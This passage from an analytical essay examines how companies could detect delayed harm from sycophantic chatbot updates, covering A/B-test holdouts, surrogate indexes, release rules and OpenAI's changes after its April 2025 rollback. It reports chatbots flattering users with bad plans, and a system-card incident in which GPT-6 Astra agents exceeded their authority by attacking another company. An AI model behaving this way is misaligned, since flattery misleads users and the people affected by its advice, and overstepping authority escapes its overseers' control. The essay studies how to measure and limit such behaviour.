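|---|---|---|
| Facebook ranked some users' feeds with fewer checks on quality, such as clickbait filters | Higher activity after one month | Lower activity after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the holdout group's after three months |
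| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |

A sycophantic update resembles these changes more than a typical Netflix test does, because it gives people something enjoyable but lowers quality. The 95% is therefore reassuring about most updates, but not about sycophantic ones. Sigerson and colleagues suggest that chatbots may pose a problem like that of feeds and search engines, but they report no chatbot experiments.

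Even the late results in the table record activity and watch time, which show what was good for Facebook and YouTube but may not show what was good for users. A woman who lost her job, for example, might spend more time on both. A company that only checks its usual metrics after a year will still be measuring satisfaction. To find delayed harm, it would have to survey both groups or link them to outside records. It could also assign whole households or workplaces to one version, then survey the relatives and colleagues who never used it.

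Holdouts require engineers to maintain an old model, and the users who keep it go without improvements. After five updates, the comparison no longer shows which update did the harm. Teams also tend to stop tests with very good or very bad early results, so the experiments that run for a year are unrepresentative. Retention also changes slowly. For changes to social media feeds, the experts estimate that the effect on daily use takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect approaches that size exponentially, a two-week test will show little more than a quarter of it.

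A company can search users' conversations for regret without asking them anything, as Sharma and colleagues did. They first used a small model to screen out irrelevant conversations. It kept almost 90% of those with a moderate or severe risk, so the larger model never graded roughly a tenth of them.

The bigger weakness is that privacy restrictions limited the researchers to single conversations, so they couldn't connect a regret voiced in a new chat with the earlier advice. OpenAI already has a safeguard that combines safety signals across a user's conversations, and has evaluated it on chats about self-harm and violence. A similar system could match regrets with earlier advice, although many people would dislike a company keeping a record of their mistakes. It would still miss users who were misled but remain happy with the advice.

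None of these methods includes the sister's rating unless somebody asks her for it. In the example of the missed birthday dinner, the advice was worth 2 to the user and −5 to her sister, but the user came to value the outcome at +1. If the sister weights the user's benefit half as much as her own loss, she values the outcome at −5 + 1 = −4. The two ratings add up to −3, so including the sister's is enough to show that the advice did harm.

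The sister would be no more impartial than the user. She might rate honest advice poorly because it went against her, so a company would need both ratings. The company also couldn't contact her without revealing that the user had been talking about her. A more practical option is to recruit couples, siblings or flatmates who both agree to take part in a study, though people who get along well enough to do that probably have milder quarrels. If the harm is spread across many strangers, the company has no obvious person to ask.

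### When an early measure can stand in for a late one

A company that has to decide this week needs an early measure that predicts the late one. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, worked out when this is legitimate. They start with two datasets. One comes from an experiment and shows who got the treatment and how they did early on, but not how they did in the end. The other shows early and late results for different people, but not who was treated. The surrogate index is the late outcome that the second dataset predicts from a person's early results:

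$$\text{index}(s, x) = \mathbb{E}\left[Y \mid S = s,\ X = x\right]$$

Here *Y* is the late outcome, *S* stands for the early measures (the surrogates), and *X* is what researchers knew about the person beforehand. A company can compute the index for everyone in its A/B test and compare the two versions' averages.

The difference equals the true effect on the late outcome under three conditions. Nothing that affects the outcome may also have determined who got which version, which random assignment ensures. Early results must predict late ones in the same way in both datasets. And the surrogacy condition must hold:

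$$W \perp Y \mid S, X$$

*W* records which version a person got, and ⊥ means statistically independent. Once we know a person's early results and background, knowing which version they got must not help us predict their late outcome. In practice, this requires the update to affect the late outcome only through the surrogate.

The method can work well. Athey and colleagues tested it on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of data from four places. They used three of the places to learn how early employment, earnings and benefits predict later employment, and withheld the later results for the fourth, Riverside. The first six quarters of data were enough to estimate the programme's long-term effect there, with a standard error 35% smaller than waiting nine years would have given. The condition roughly held, which makes sense because such a programme helps people in the long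 run largely by getting them into work early.

Satisfaction has no such relation to the user's later welfare. Suppose that, in a company's past data, 80% of users who clicked thumbs-up did well in the following months, compared with 40% of those who didn't. An update then raises the share who click thumbs-up from 70% to 80%. The extra ten in every hundred are people with bad plans whom the new model flatters, which cuts their chance of doing well from 40% to 20%. (All the figures are invented.)

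| Model | Users who click thumbs-up | Users the index predicts will do well | Users who do well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 70% | 68% | 68% |
| Sycophantic update | 80% | 72% | 66% |

The index predicts an improvement of four points, but users do two points worse. Among those who click thumbs-up, the share who do well falls from 80% to 72.5%, so knowing which version a person used now helps predict her outcome even when we already know her click. That violates the surrogacy condition. Satisfaction used to predict good outcomes because better advice raised it, but flattery raises satisfaction without improving the advice.

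Athey and colleagues describe the same failure with advertisements. Clicks on informative adverts predict purchases, but clickbait gets clicks from people with no interest in the product. They recommend using several surrogates, such as clicks together with time spent on the seller's website. A company could combine thumbs-ups with a grade for how sycophantic each answer was. In the example, a perfect grader would identify the ten flattered users, and the index would correctly predict 66%. But the company would need to have already followed some such users and found that only 20% do well.

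Collecting more early data can't replace that step. When the late outcome and the version never appear in the same dataset, no one can tell from the data that the surrogacy condition has failed. Someone has to wait for the late outcomes in at least a few experiments. *Evaluating for the Long Term* reaches the same conclusion from the experience of platforms. The clearest example of such a check is *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a study of how a business chooses which customers to target. It compares the index's estimates with the customers' actual revenue after 18 months, and from the second month on the two were indistinguishable. Choosing customers by their revenue in the first one to six months, without an index, did no detectably better than the existing policy. But a business can read its revenue from its accounts, and it has no comparable record of its users' careers and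 friendships.

A surrogate that has passed this check can stop predicting the later outcome once people optimize for it. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a company whose users are usually still active after 60 days if they are active after 7. A team then sends everyone a notification every seven days, which raises 7-day activity without building the habit that kept users active at 60 days. Training on immediate ratings had a similar effect in the shopping experiment. The experts also warn against using a surrogate that works for one type of change to judge another. Satisfaction might predict later outcomes well for updates that improve coding but badly for updates that change the chatbot's personality.

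Sycophancy scores don't reward flattery, but apparently nobody has shown that one predicts later harm. Jiang and colleagues' test involves no users, so it includes no harm to predict. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the share of supporting arguments predicted how far people's choices moved, but people chose within minutes, and their choices were often no worse. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues found that a sycophantic chatbot had small effects on users' social lives, which is evidence that large differences in sycophancy matter later. A company can't use that trial to judge whether a score of 6% is worse for users than one of 5%.

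Sharma and colleagues found the nearest thing to a warning sign in real use. Among risky conversations, those in which the user treated the AI as an authority or was emotionally attached to it more often showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief or taken an action they regretted. These attitudes may help a company decide which conversations to follow up, but they describe the user more than the chatbot's sycophancy, and the researchers identified both the attitudes and the harm from the same transcript.

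### Three rules for one update

The invented update discussed earlier gives users 20 units of extra satisfaction per 1,000 conversations and causes one unrecorded harm of 50 units. Suppose it also raises the number of sycophantic answers from 20 to 60 per 1,000. A company that knows about the rise but not the harm could respond in several ways.

The company could estimate the harm its metric misses and subtract a penalty from the update's gain for each additional sycophantic answer. The correct penalty is 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25 units. The update breaks even at 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5, so with any higher penalty the company would rightly reject it, even if it underestimated the harm by half. This is the only one of the three rules that weighs harm against benefit, so under it the company would also rightly accept an equally sycophantic update with a gain of 200.

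A single penalty for sycophantic answers treats them all as equally harmful, but praising a bad poem does far less harm than praising a resignation letter. Separate penalties for different topics would help, but each would need its own evidence. Until there are outcome data, people who want to ship the update can also argue for a lower penalty, and nobody can prove them wrong.

A release rule can also set a maximum sycophancy score that applies however much users like the update. If the limit is 50 sycophantic answers per 1,000, this update fails at 60. The rule assumes that the score tracks harm and that the limit is roughly right. It would wrongly block the update with the gain of 200, and wrongly pass one that stayed just under the limit but was sycophantic mainly about resignations and divorces.

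A version can also pass a limit by luck. If the company tests each version on 1,000 prompts, a version with a true rate of 6% will pass a 5% limit about one time in ten. If it builds ten such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 65%. OpenAI made many candidates for its April 2025 update, so this risk is realistic. Retesting the chosen version on new prompts would remove most of the risk.

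The last option is to let testers who have spent time with the model block a launch if they think something is wrong. This needs no score, so it can catch a problem nobody has thought to measure. If OpenAI had used this rule in April 2025, its testers' unease could have stopped the update. But testers would have to recognise the flattery, and they also judge answers before knowing the consequences.

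A tester's veto makes more sense as a reason to pause an update and investigate than as a final verdict. Suppose one update in ten is harmful, and testers object to 80% of the harmful updates and 20% of the rest. Out of 100 updates, they would rightly stop 8 and wrongly stop 18. If each harmful update does 30 units of harm and each good one brings 20 units of benefit, final vetoes would prevent 240 units of harm but forgo 360 units of benefit. If a veto only delays an update while further tests settle the matter, and the delay loses a tenth of the benefit, the false alarms would forgo only 36 units.

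Until someone can justify how much weight a release decision should give the harm from sycophancy, the best arrangement is probably a limit on the kinds that tests can detect and a temporary veto for everything else. The company could then use follow-up surveys to estimate that weight and adjust the limit to match.

### What companies have done since May 2025

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, "even when metrics like A/B testing look ...". It also said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and would give hands-on testing more weight. Some releases would have an opt-in "alpha" phase for users to give direct feedback, and OpenAI would explain the known limitations of even small updates.

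The post sets no maximum score and doesn't say who decides when the testers and the metrics disagree. None of the promised changes involves asking users or anyone else how the advice turned out. The changes should make it easier to catch flattery that an expert can spot in a conversation, as HH's was, but they don't measure harm that appears later.

OpenAI's next major model seems to have been much less sycophantic. *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, a page on the benchmark-results website Wizwand, lists preliminary figures for the main version of GPT-5, in which the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. If these figures are right, somebody was counting sycophantic answers in live A/B tests, which OpenAI admits its April test wasn't equipped to do. But a fall of 75% could mean a drop from 8% of answers to 2% or from 0.8%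 to 0.2%, and many more people would be affected in the first case.

The count is also only as accurate as the grader. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors on answers alone, and the best one ranked a random sycophantic answer above a random non-sycophantic one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A grader that also reads the user's message should do better, because the message shows what the answer is agreeing with.

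According to the September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced alignment evaluations that Astra models had to pass before employees could use them widely, and paused work that didn't meet its new safeguards. It did so because of Astra's hacking abilities and an incident in which its agents had attacked another company. This is a precedent for blocking a model's use because of its behaviour, though the behaviour at issue was exceeding its authority rather than sycophancy.

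The test in the card that comes closest to measuring sycophancy covers emotional reliance among users under 18, and Astra did better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also states that its models shouldn't encourage exclusive or dependent relationships with users of any age. The tests deliberately use difficult cases, so the company warns that the scores don't estimate how often the problems occur in normal use. The scores can therefore be used to set a limit but not to put a price on the harm, which requires a number of harms per 1,000 conversations. OpenAI also changes its tests and graders over time and advises against comparing scores from different cards. A fixed limit would therefore need a fixed test alongside the changing ones, or the company could tighten or relax its standard without noticing.

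One of the card's methods is worth copying for sycophancy. OpenAI plots how safely a model handles harmful requests against how helpful it is with legitimate ones, and reports that Astra improved on both. A similar chart of false agreements against false disagreements would show whether a model had become less sycophantic by disagreeing with users even when they were right.

Independent results don't show steady progress. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, published in August 2026, Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest reversal rate at 5.3%, followed by models including GPT-4.1 mini at 6.7%. The five GPT models together reversed 12% of the time. Since no commercial model exceeded 17.5%, the three GPT models newer than GPT-4.1 mini must have averaged about 11% or more. These were smaller models, and OpenAI's flagships may do better. These rates can't be compared with the 9% of guidance conversations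 in which Anthropic's classifier found sycophancy, because the tests forced verdicts on set topics, while the 9% comes from real conversations that mostly gave the model less reason to give in.

OpenAI rolled back an update over sycophancy in April 2025, but only after it had reached everyone. If a company blocks a launch in private, there may be no public record of it, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the company is keeping its promise. To check, a regulator could require the company to set its test and its limit before building an update, and to hand over the scores of the versions it rejected and its testers' written objections. To track the late costs, the regulator would need data that companies have less reason to collect, such as a yearly survey of people who took a chatbot's advice and, where they agree, of the people the advice was about.
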